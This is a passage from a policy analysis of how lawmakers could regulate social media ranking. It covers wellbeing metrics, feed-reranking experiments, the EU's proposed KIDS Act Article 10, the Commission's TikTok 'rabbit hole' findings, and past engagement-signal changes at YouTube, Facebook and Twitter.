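Platforms could instead ask users how satisfied they are. They already run such surveys, but collect far fewer answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a good guide to satisfaction. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. It can also compare satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, users probably value the content but find it hard to stop.

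A more specific question is how long people wanted to spend on the platform. Subtracting that from the time they spent gives a measure of "regretful use". In the table's "harder to stop" row, the user wanted 5 items and viewed 10. Regretful use is a useful warning sign of compulsive use but a poor target to minimise, because someone who has stopped using the platform has none.

Which survey to use depends on the rule. If the rule sets a weight on W in the ranking formula, the platform needs a value of W for every post. It could ask some users whether posts were worth their time, train a model on their answers and use it to predict everyone else's. W would then include the model's errors, and the people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them.

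A minimum level of wellbeing can use slower measures, such as regretful use over a month, because the platform doesn't have to calculate them for each post. To find out whether the ranking caused a change, the platform would need a holdout group of users who don't get the new ranking. The wellbeing metrics in the EU's proposed KIDS Act will also have to suit their purpose.

### Experiments that added a social aim

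Researchers have tested feeds ranked for a goal besides engagement, usually reducing political hostility. Reducing hostility is not the same as improving wellbeing, but the experiments show whether a platform can change its ranking to serve a second goal and how that affects use.

#### Hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of the experiment on X that moved hostile posts up or down. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw before the reranking.

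Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel trials, each with a control group. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. Over the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down in one trial and added more of them in the other.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
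| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Change in anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Change in sadness while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers equate the changes in warmth with about three years of change in US polarization, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first trial runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted.

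Neither trial found a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. That is encouraging, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance in a sample of 727, but if it were real, it would be a serious loss of engagement for a company.

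#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger and longer test, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking methods and tested three entries and two methods of their own. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed volunteers' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The final sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with normal feeds.

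| Method | What the extension did | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
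| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of average growth in US polarization. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

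The effect on use varied by platform. Participants spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why. The increase on X is evidence against the claim that any goal besides engagement must reduce use. But the researchers did not measure revenue, and time spent is only a rough guide to it.

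Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their wellbeing did not detectably change. A law would therefore favour these feeds if it defined W as low polarization, but count against them if it defined W as users' own experience. The legislator has to choose between these definitions before anyone can set λ or w.

The study probably understated the effects its methods would have in practice. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on phones, and it could not change what other people posted. If a whole platform adopted one of these methods, politicians and journalists might make their posts less hostile to gain reach, but they might also learn to write hostile posts that the software fails to recognise.

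There are other reasons for caution. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The last survey drew 3,739 responses, down from 16,823 at sign-up, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

#### Extreme users on Bluesky

Users can get a less hostile feed without enjoying it less. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 US users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues gave participants an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed that made toxic posts and very frequent posters less prominent.

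Engagement ranking on Bluesky increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 election and by nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so these results may not hold on other platforms.

This result may differ from the worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge because of what the challenge's feeds added. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in users' experience, and both inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow. The method that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down did not significantly worsen users' experience. A regulator who wants to reduce hostility with the least harm to that experience should therefore probably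 start with reordering posts.

### Objections to regulating the objective

#### There is no agreed measure of wellbeing

Legislators can choose a measure that fits the harm they are concerned about, without a complete theory of wellbeing. People disagree about what a good life is, and the same feed can score well on one survey and badly on another. To address compulsive use, legislators can measure how much of their use people regret, and to address divisive content, they can use people's own ratings of the political posts they see. They could also require that no measure on a short list get worse, which would stop a company from reducing hostility by making its feed miserable to use.

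A more serious problem is that companies would learn to raise the score without helping anyone. A platform could ask its questions just after a funny video, or word them to encourage positive answers. The regulator can limit this by having an independent body write the questions and select the people who answer them. The regulator should also keep the answers it uses to judge compliance out of the platform's training data, because a ranking model trained on them would learn to raise the score whether or not users were better off.

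#### Governments would choose values

A state that can order platforms to promote wellbeing can define wellbeing to suit itself. China's rules aim, among other things, to promote "the Socialist core value view", according to AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Even careful researchers have to make political judgments. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to bipartisanship as one of their eight features, but a party may have good reasons to refuse a compromise.

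Chenyan Jia, who worked on that experiment, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts instead of removing them because of concerns about censorship. Moving posts is a reasonable safeguard for volunteers in a ten-day study, but it is a much weaker defence against a charge of censorship when a government orders it, because few people scroll far enough to find a post that the software has pushed down.

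Brady offers a different defence in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, saying his feed evened out the influence of different users without any "top-down decision about content itself". Limiting how much space one person can take up does avoid judging opinions. But according to Northwestern's description, the feed also makes toxic posts less likely to appear, which requires someone to decide what counts as toxic.

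The best answer is to let users supply the values. When someone says that a post was not worth their time, the platform can rank similar posts lower for that person without the government having to judge those posts. This works for harms that users recognise in themselves, such as use they later regret. It works less well for polarization, because a person may enjoy a post that makes them despise their neighbours.

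#### A platform has many objectives

Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* reports that outsiders know little about what each model in a recommender optimises. A rule on the final score can fail because of what an earlier model removes. Suppose a first model keeps only the two posts with the highest expected engagement, A and B. At λ = 2, the final score puts A first with 1.40, although C would have scored 1.76 if the first model had not discarded it.

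Staff targets can have a similar effect. If managers reward a team for raising viewing time, the team can do it through notifications or a new source of candidate posts, without changing the scoring formula. The formula would still pass an inspection, even though the product was moving against the formula's aim.

Both problems are reasons to apply a minimum to the finished feed, because the company would then be responsible for a breach whichever model or team caused it. A regulator could also require the company to test each major change with a holdout group before launch, record the effects on revenue and on the chosen measure of wellbeing, and reject any change that took wellbeing below the minimum.

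The DSA already requires the largest platforms to have a compliance team independent of their operations, with direct access to management. Legislators could give the head of that team the power to block a launch, and require any executive bonus that depends on engagement to depend on the wellbeing measure too.

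## Rules on clicks, watch time and other engagement signals

Legislators can restrict the signals a platform uses to pursue its objective without regulating the objective itself. Most such rules discourage implicit signals, such as viewing time, and favour explicit ones, such as a chosen topic or a tap on "not interested". The EU has done the most to regulate signals. Since July 2025, the European Commission has issued guidelines on signals for minors, proposed a binding law, and named viewing time as a signal that TikTok should switch off.

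### Five ways to draft the rule

| Rule | Possible wording | What a platform could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | "Platforms may not use viewing time to rank videos" | Predict something closely related, such as whether the user will finish a video |
| Cap | "Viewing time may have a weight of at most 0.5" | Shrink every other weight in proportion, which restores the old order |
| Off by default | "Viewing time may count only if the user switches it on" | Press users to switch it on |
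| No sole reliance | "Viewing time may not be the only signal" | Add another signal with almost no weight |
| Priority for explicit signals | "Stated preferences must have the greatest weight" | Measure viewing in units that make its weight look small, or count likes as stated preferences |

A European Parliament committee has asked the Commission to consider prohibiting "engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). That phrase covers much more than viewing time, and might even include a plain list of the most-liked posts, which uses engagement but nothing about the viewer. A ban on one named signal is clearer, but it still has to specify whether the platform may use that signal as an input, as a training label or as a term in the score.

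The two rules at the bottom of the table sound similar but can have very different effects. Suppose the three posts from the earlier example are videos. The platform predicts how many minutes the user will watch each one, and how likely the user is to say yes if asked "Do you want more like this?" The weight on minutes stays at 1, and only the weight on "yes" changes.

| Post | Minutes | Chance of "yes" | Score, minutes only | Score, "yes" × 0.01 | Score, "yes" × 1.1 | Score, "yes" × 2.5 |
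|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a friend's holiday | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.406 | 1.06 | 1.90 |
| B, an angry political clip | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.003 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| C, a recipe | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.308 | 1.18 | 2.30 |

A weight of 0.01 on the explicit signal satisfies a rule against relying solely on engagement, but it doesn't change the ranking. At 1.1, the explicit signal has more weight than engagement, as a priority rule might require, but B still ranks first. C overtakes B only when the weight on "yes" exceeds 1.4, and A overtakes B only when it exceeds 2.

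Even a weight of 2 on "yes" can have little effect if the platform can choose the units for viewing time. Measured in seconds, the viewing times are 24, 60 and 18. With a weight of 1 on seconds and 2 on "yes", the scores are 25.2, 60.6 and 19.6, so the explicit signal has almost no influence.

A drafter can avoid this problem by defining priority by its effect on the ranking. The rule could require the ranking to follow the explicit signal in at least, say, 90% of cases where the two kinds of signal order a pair of posts differently. In the example, they order all three pairs differently. At a weight of 1.1, the ranking follows the explicit signal for one pair, putting C above A, and at 2.5 it does so for all three. An inspector could run this test on a platform's stored predictions, whatever units the platform uses.

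A default is weaker if platforms can freely press users to change it. A 16-year-old who sees a full-screen offer of "a better feed" every morning will probably accept it eventually. The rule should therefore limit how often a platform may ask, require neutral wording, and state whether a minor can agree without a parent.

### Where a like belongs

A like is hard to classify. The user taps the button on purpose, as with a survey answer, but may only want to encourage a friend. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat scrolling and clicks as implicit signals, and selected preferences, feedback and surveys as explicit ones, according to *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors* by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. A like could count as a click or as feedback. The institute's *New EU Guidelines Set to Strengthen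 Digital Safety for Children in Europe* groups likes and saves with clicks as engagement, and the Commission also counts liking as engagement in its case against TikTok.

The classification matters a great deal under a priority rule. If likes count as explicit signals, a platform can comply by ranking posts on expected likes, which is ordinary engagement ranking with a different main signal.

One workable approach is to sort engagement signals by whether the user is making a request about the feed. Pressing a button marked "show me more like this" is such a request, while putting a heart under a holiday photo is not. Most other signals can be sorted the same way.

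| Action | What the user has requested | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Watching, pausing or scrolling past | Nothing | Implicit |
| Liking, sharing or commenting | Nothing about the feed | Implicit, unless the button says it will change the feed |
| Saving a post | To find that post again | Implicit for recommending other posts |
| Following an account | Posts from that account | Explicit for that account only |
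| Searching | Results for that search | Explicit for those results only |
| Choosing a topic or tapping "not interested" | A change to the feed | Explicit |
| Answering "was this worth your time?" | Nothing, but the answer states an opinion | Explicit |

A platform could relabel its like button to move it into the explicit category. That would be acceptable if users understood the new label, since people who don't want more of something could then stop tapping the button. A notice in the terms and conditions should not be enough.

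### The 2025 guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes them as the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit from explicit signals.

The guidelines expect platforms not to design recommender systems that process implicit signals from minors, unless doing so is in the child's best interests. They say platforms should rely more on surveys and on topics minors select, and that a minor's feedback should have a "lasting impact" on the feed. The institute wanted the Commission to clarify how platforms can achieve this. The request is sensible because a platform could act on a tap on "not interested" for a day and then go back to recommending the same kind of content.

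The exception for best interests is wide. A platform could argue, perhaps sometimes correctly, that viewing time helps it find videos that suit a child's age. The drafters could have narrowed the exception by requiring the platform to show that no explicit signal would serve the same purpose.

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform complies with Article 28. The Commission planned to evaluate them during 2026, according to a document published by the European Parliament (2026).

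### Article 10 of the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission put forward a binding version on 17 September 2026, the date on the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, sets out the duties in Article 10. A recommender system must not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and the provider must build in metrics for quality, safety and mental health. The provider must also:

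- give "priority and primary weight" to preferences that the user has stated;
- disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit signals from the minor's behaviour;
- not rely on personal data collected outside the service;
- not expose minors to suggested content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from repeated encounters.

These duties protect everyone under 18. Galissaire notes that the act's design rules apply unless the provider has established through an age check that the user is an adult, so an adult who refuses the check would also get the restricted feed. Dreyer writes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the rules apply even where people watch without an account, as they can on YouTube. The act does not cover messaging services.

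#### "Solely" or "off by default"

Press accounts conflict on the act's most important point, which is how it restricts engagement signals. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would stop platforms from "relying solely" on these signals to recommend content to children. Such a rule might change nothing, as the worked example showed. Rijo instead reports that the act disables recommendations based on implicit signals unless someone switches them on.

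Rijo's version is the better guide because it follows Article 10 duty by duty, while Martin summarises the act in one sentence at the end of a report on TikTok. The two versions are compatible. By default, implicit signals may not drive a minor's recommendations at all. Martin's wording describes the limit that applies if someone switches those signals on, when the platform still cannot rely on engagement alone because stated preferences must have primary weight.

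#### What Article 10 leaves open

Rijo reports that the definition of implicit signals appears in Recital 28. In EU law, a recital helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. Since the default depends entirely on this term, legislators should define it in an article that also states whether it includes likes, shares and saves.

"Primary weight" has the problem with units described above, and a test based on pairs of posts would solve it. The bar on outside data also needs to define what counts as outside, because a company that runs a video app and a shopping app could argue that they are one service.

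As Rijo describes it, the duty to build in metrics doesn't set a level that a platform must reach. A company could measure its young users' mental health, find that it had declined and still comply. Legislators who want more can combine the metrics with a minimum of the kind already discussed for objectives.

The clause on repeated encounters may matter more than the rest of the article, because it addresses cumulative harm directly. A platform can also obey it without measuring engagement. To limit dieting videos to three a day, a platform needs a record of what it has shown the user, but not of how long she watched. A drafter could define "exposure records" separately from engagement signals and allow platforms to keep them for this purpose.

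#### Current stage

The act is still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for public comments. The Commission will summarise the responses for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. Both must agree to the act before it becomes binding, and either may seek changes to Article 10.

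### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission already has some power over engagement signals through the DSA, and it used that power against TikTok on 6 November 2026. It preliminarily found that the For You feed breaches the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that can harm them. According to Martin, officials told reporters that the case had directly inspired the KIDS Act's rule on engagement signals.

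#### The alleged mechanism

The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release's example of someone who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, which the system treats as a positive sign of interest and a reason to recommend more.

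Implicit signals such as viewing time reveal little about why someone watches. A teenager who keeps watching dieting videos because they upset her produces much the same viewing data as one who enjoys them. An explicit signal, such as a request to see less of something, could separate the two, but the Commission alleges that TikTok's system gives viewing time priority over such requests.

#### The evidence

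Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They also studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including videos from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". The case is therefore about showing such videos repeatedly, a problem that removing prohibited videos would not have solved.

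They also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work well. TikTok uses "dispersion" techniques to vary the feed, but the Commission considers them ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" option stops working after a while. TikTok accepts in its own risk report that repeated viewing of some permitted content may harm wellbeing (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

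Amnesty International had reported a similar pattern. In some of its tests, a child's account went in less than an hour from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some mentioning suicidal thoughts (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*).

The Commission's evidence is hard for outsiders to assess, because officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators can show that a feed repeats itself without that access, but to show that viewing time causes the repetition, and that removing this signal would help, they need the internal documents or an experiment in which TikTok switches the signal off for some users.

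#### The remedy sought

The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change its feed's design. For example, Bot Mutiny reports, the Commission thinks TikTok should stop using viewing time to recommend videos, give explicit preferences a bigger role, improve its user controls and test the algorithm regularly. The findings concern vulnerable adults as well as minors, so this remedy could reach people the KIDS Act would not.

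Disabling viewing time as a signal would weaken the alleged mechanism but might not stop it. The Commission's description includes likes, which do not appear in that example. A platform could also infer interest from whether a user replays a video or opens the comments. Explicit signals can produce the same result, since a teenager with an eating disorder may choose weight loss as a topic and ask for more.

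A direct limit on repetition would cover all these routes. Isola argues that the test of TikTok's safeguards is whether they reduce how often, and for how long, users receive successive recommendations whose repetition makes them harmful. TikTok could meet this test whether or not it used viewing time as a signal, and the Commission would not have to predict which signal the company might use next.

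#### TikTok's response and the next steps

TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort the platform's architecture. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In the remarks that Dittmer quotes, TikTok does not identify the alleged errors. TikTok now has the right to examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, so it can present any evidence it has that "not interested" has a lasting effect.

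The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The two sides could also settle, as they did in December 2025, when the Commission closed the advertising transparency part of the proceedings by accepting binding commitments from TikTok. Commitments on ranking would produce a working example sooner than a long dispute over a fine, though TikTok would have more say in the terms.

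Progress has been slow. The November findings are the fifth set of preliminary findings against TikTok, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). Dittmer blames the DSA's design, under which regulators must prove that a platform's measures fall short without clear standards set in advance. Article 10 would set some of those standards for minors.

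#### How the February findings differ

The Commission had already issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design on 6 February 2026. The table compares the two cases, and the TikTok details come from the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Compulsive use | Repeated exposure to harmful content |
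| Design at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system | How the recommender system responds to watching and liking |
| Existing safeguards criticised | Screen-time and parental controls | Dispersion, feed refresh and "not interested" |
| Examples of changes sought | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender system | Rely on explicit preferences, disable viewing time, improve controls, test regularly |

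Officials called the November findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Regulators had already listed TikTok's recommender system among its addictive features in February, but they asked TikTok only to adapt it, whereas the November findings identify a specific signal.

The two sets of changes would address different problems. If TikTok removed infinite scroll but kept its ranking, a user would see the same run of dieting videos with a pause between batches. Changing only the ranking might make the videos more varied, but the user could find it just as hard to stop watching.

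### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover adults as well as minors. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2026 that it would target "addictive and harmful design practices", and Malay Mail (2026) reported that the Commission planned to propose it towards the end of the year. On 9 November Isola still described it as forthcoming.

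Isola expects that it may require companies to give consumers effective controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Those features affect how easily people stop watching, not which video comes next, so a rule limited to them would not regulate ranking signals. Von der Leyen also promised strict limits on the use of artificial intelligence in social media. Ranking models are a form of AI, so a broadly worded limit could cover them.

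For now, a regulator should not count on this act to address engagement signals. It could still matter for adults, whom the KIDS Act mostly leaves out. If the drafters wanted this act to cover ranking, they could add viewing time to its list of features that a consumer may switch off.

### The case for long-term user value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants regulators to do more than change how signals are prioritised. In its comments on the draft guidelines, it argued that recommender systems should optimise for "long-term user value" instead of engagement. The term comes from its *Better Feeds* report and means outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences".

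The argument is that clicks and scrolling often record automatic behaviour, while a survey or a choice of topics lets people think about what they want. Engagement ranking then gives people more of whatever holds their attention in the moment, and some automatic use of this kind is associated with poorer health. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this argument, but neither the argument nor the model establishes how much viewing on real platforms is automatic.

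Explicit signals may also fail to reflect long-term value. Someone may ask for more videos by an influencer and regret it a year later. The institute therefore proposes explicit signals as a practical tool, together with checks on the results. It asks for disclosure of the data and weights that recommender systems use, and for long-term holdout tests of how design changes affect minors, including those most at risk.

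Holdout groups raise an ethical problem when the change being tested is a safety measure. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of the case of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not show that the changes would have saved him. But a regulator who requires holdout groups should set a short time limit, keep the group no larger than a reliable result requires, and make the company end the test as soon as the evidence favours the safer design. A company should not withhold a measure from minors at all if good evidence already supports it.

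### The case for watch time

A strict rule against using viewing time also has drawbacks, most obviously a shortage of data. Suppose someone watches 200 videos a day, taps "not interested" twice a day and answers one survey a month. After 30 days the platform has 6,000 viewing records, 60 taps and one survey answer. New users and people who never touch the controls give no explicit signals, so a feed built only on those signals would be much the same for all of them.

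Viewing time can also correct worse signals. If a user clicks on a misleading title and leaves after three seconds, a system that counts clicks records a success, while one that measures viewing time records a failure. Stated preferences also contain errors, because people forget to update them and some choose topics they would like to care about, then skip the videos.

A rule that removes viewing history entirely also makes users' stated preferences harder to use, even though it is meant to promote them. A platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of those answers, and a user's viewing history is probably one of the most useful inputs for that prediction. In its comments, the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked the Commission to advise platforms on using predictions based on explicit preferences. The Commission should specify in that advice whether platforms may use viewing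 history to make these predictions.

As a compromise, a law could let a platform use viewing history to estimate whether a user would call a post worthwhile, but forbid it to rank posts by how long it expects the user to watch. Under this rule, the platform in the worked example would rank the videos only by the "yes" column, in the order C, A, B.

The compromise does not improve privacy, because the platform still records what people watch. It is also harder to enforce. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a ranking system receives viewing data at all, but has to examine the training labels and the final score to see how the system uses the data. The simpler rule in Article 10 is probably worth the loss of relevance for minors, provided it comes with a limit on repetition. The compromise is the better starting point for adults, who lose more from a blunt rule and can better judge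 what was worth their time.

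## What happened when platforms changed their engagement signals

Platforms have changed their engagement signals several times without a law requiring it, and these changes are the closest thing to a test of regulating them. The evidence is uneven because the companies hold most of the data, and much of what outsiders know comes from company announcements and leaked documents.

| Change | Old main signal | New signal | Main reason | Source of the results |
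|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Clicks | Watch time | Misleading videos won clicks | YouTube's own statements |
| YouTube, from about 2016 | Watch time | Watch time plus survey ratings | People regret some of what they watch | YouTube's own statements |
| Facebook, 2018 | A mix of likes, clicks and viewing time | Comments, reshares and reactions, especially between friends | Conversation was supposed to be better for people than passive viewing | Leaked internal documents |
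| Facebook, 2021, civic posts only | Predicted comments and shares | Neither of these | Civic posts that drew many reactions were often of low quality | Leaked documents and press reports |
| Facebook Reels, announced in 2026 | Likes and watch time | The same, plus predicted survey answers | Engagement missed what people were interested in | Meta's engineering blog |

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

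Before 2012, YouTube chose suggested videos largely by how many clicks they would attract. In 2012, YouTube explained that this had rewarded videos people opened and then abandoned, including ones with suggestive thumbnails. It began to favour videos that would increase the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. YouTube later extended the change to search results.

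The change also served YouTube's commercial interests. The company pointed out that households still watched several hours of television a day and that longer viewing gave its partners more chances to earn money.

When YouTube began emphasizing time spent watching over clicks, views fell by 20% at once, according to a later account by the company. The effect on total viewing time is less clear. YouTube said in 2012 that it rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. If that rise and the 20% drop in views covered the same period, total viewing time would have fallen by about 7%. YouTube had the full data, which Softpedia lacked, but it also had a reason to present the change as a success.

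The longer trend looks better for YouTube, which told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change (*The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*). YouTube could have gained viewers anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from the new signal.

In 2012 YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. It later accepted that some viewing has little value, such as when people stay up late watching random videos. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

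YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Suppose two videos each hold people for ten minutes, but 80% of viewers would give the first four or five stars and only 30% would rate the second that highly. Valued watchtime would average eight minutes per viewer for the first video and three for the second. Most people never see a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their answers and checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

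YouTube's account gives no figure for how much the surveys improved satisfaction. YouTube also acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore lets the judgments of trained raters override the other signals.

By 2026 YouTube no longer described its ranking in terms of one main signal. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* covers a September interview with Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube. Beaupré said that people sometimes keep watching only because they are waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said that each signal's importance varies between people, and even for the same person over time. Viewing time may matter more on a television, and likes more on a phone, where they are easier to give. If that is accurate, a legal cap on "the weight of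 watch time" would have no single number to apply to on YouTube. A rule based on how often the finished ranking follows users' stated preferences would avoid this problem.

### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by how much interaction they were likely to cause, especially between friends and family. It called the measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The Wall Street Journal published the weights in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. A like earned one point, a reaction such as "angry" or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The formula then adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were.

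With these weights and before any adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes earns 100 points, while a political post that starts an argument and draws ten long comments earns 300.

Facebook presented its Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking change as good for users, but its own surveys give little support for that claim. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results from leaked documents. In a 2018 test against a holdout group, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Other measures of satisfaction and relevance barely moved. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

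The change appears to have had a larger effect on what people posted. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it spread better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own choices. Still, its estimate describes an effect that ordinary experiments miss, because they change what some users see but not what politicians post.

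Facebook later reversed parts of the formula. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company's data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction in steps, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. In internal tests, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

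In 2021 the company went further for political posts, which it calls "civic", and stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares. Staff from two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also use different weights for civic and health content. A regulator could copy this approach and restrict a signal only for the subjects where it does the most harm. It would then have to define a political post, and platforms would make mistakes applying the definition.

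The staff who wrote these documents did not expect the public to read them, so they were more candid than they would have been in a press release. But the documents are a selection, and outsiders can't check the data behind them.

### Twitter: engagement against stated preference

Shortly before Twitter became X, outside researchers compared its engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed and with a feed based on what users said they wanted (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

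The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person could not see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, judging whether each tweet was political, what emotions its author expressed and whether it attacked the other political side. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Some people took part more than once, giving 1,730 sets of answers.

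Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gave the percentages in the table in an earlier version of the paper, along with the average ratings.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets attacking the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |
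| Average wish to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Average wish to see such tweets, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 |

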